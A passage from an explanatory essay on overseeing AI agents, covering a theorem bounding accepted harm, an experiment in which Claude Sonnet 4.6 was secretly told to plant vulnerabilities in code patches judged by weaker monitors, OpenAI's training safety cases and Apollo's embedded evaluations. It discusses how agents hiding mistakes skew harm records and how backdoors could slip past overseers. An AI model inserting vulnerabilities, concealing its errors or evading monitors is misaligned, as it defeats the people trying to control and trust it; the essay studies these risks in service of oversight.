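*L*/*n* ≤ *α* + ((*λ*_safe − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*n*.

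If *λ*_safe is 3 and *λ*₀ is 0, this limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. If the overseers can barely tell harmful actions from the baseline, *λ* may have to be much higher, which would make the agent less useful and slow the limit's approach to *α*.

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and the experimenters secretly told it to put a vulnerability in the most thorough patch about half the time. The overseers were ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the patch and four random files. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the problems but accepted a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases. Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12.0% and accepted no vulnerabilities. With a target of 5%, the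 rule accepted vulnerabilities in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of the problems, so most of the benefit of the thorough patches was lost.

The experimenters knew which patches contained a vulnerability, and the rule used that knowledge after every choice. In the login example, nobody would have recorded a loss, so *λ* would have fallen and the next faulty change would have been easier to accept. If people notice only one harmful patch in five, a recorded rate of 5% means a real rate of 25%. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds with bounded delays and with random errors that average out, but an agent that hides its mistakes causes errors in one direction, which do not average out.

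The theorem also assumes that the baseline is harmless, which may be false for an agent defending a network during an attack. It requires every other action to have some penalty, because the rule wouldn't block a harmful patch that every overseer scored the same as the baseline, however high *λ* was. The guarantee covers a long-run average, in which one catastrophe in 1,000 actions is a rate of only 0.1%. Overman and Bayati say that their method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

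An engineer and a regulator can both accept this theorem, whatever they think of the overseers. They still have to agree on what counts as harm and whether the record of harm is complete.

### Bringing in a second viewpoint

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much of the research on alignment safety cases for justifying systems after they are built, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this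 criticism by starting during training. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover the model's use after training.

Under the proposal, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors also get enough access to check the case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or use.

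Outside evaluators are less likely to share the company's interest in going ahead. In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see training data, source code and versions of a model saved during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

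Six Apollo staff are due to spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question is about the overseer's actual ability, and Apollo's staff will be able to run their own tests instead of relying on the engineers' opinion.

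This kind of access helps when people disagree because they have seen different evidence. An evaluator who examined the 5,000 disagreements could tell the regulator whether they support the engineers' view. An evaluator might also know a way of hiding a backdoor that the overseer doesn't. The evaluator would then judge that the overseer fails the test, and the developers would learn what the overseer was missing.

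The regulator may still have to take some of this on trust. Thezvi reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect those conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

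Outsiders face a similar difficulty with OpenAI's later proposal that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI has also called for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards could help engineers and regulators agree in advance which results should change their minds.

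Access and standards cannot provide knowledge that nobody has. If nobody can interpret the internal activity that would reveal a backdoor, the engineers, the evaluators and the regulator may all see the same evidence and trust the overseer even though the backdoor still works.
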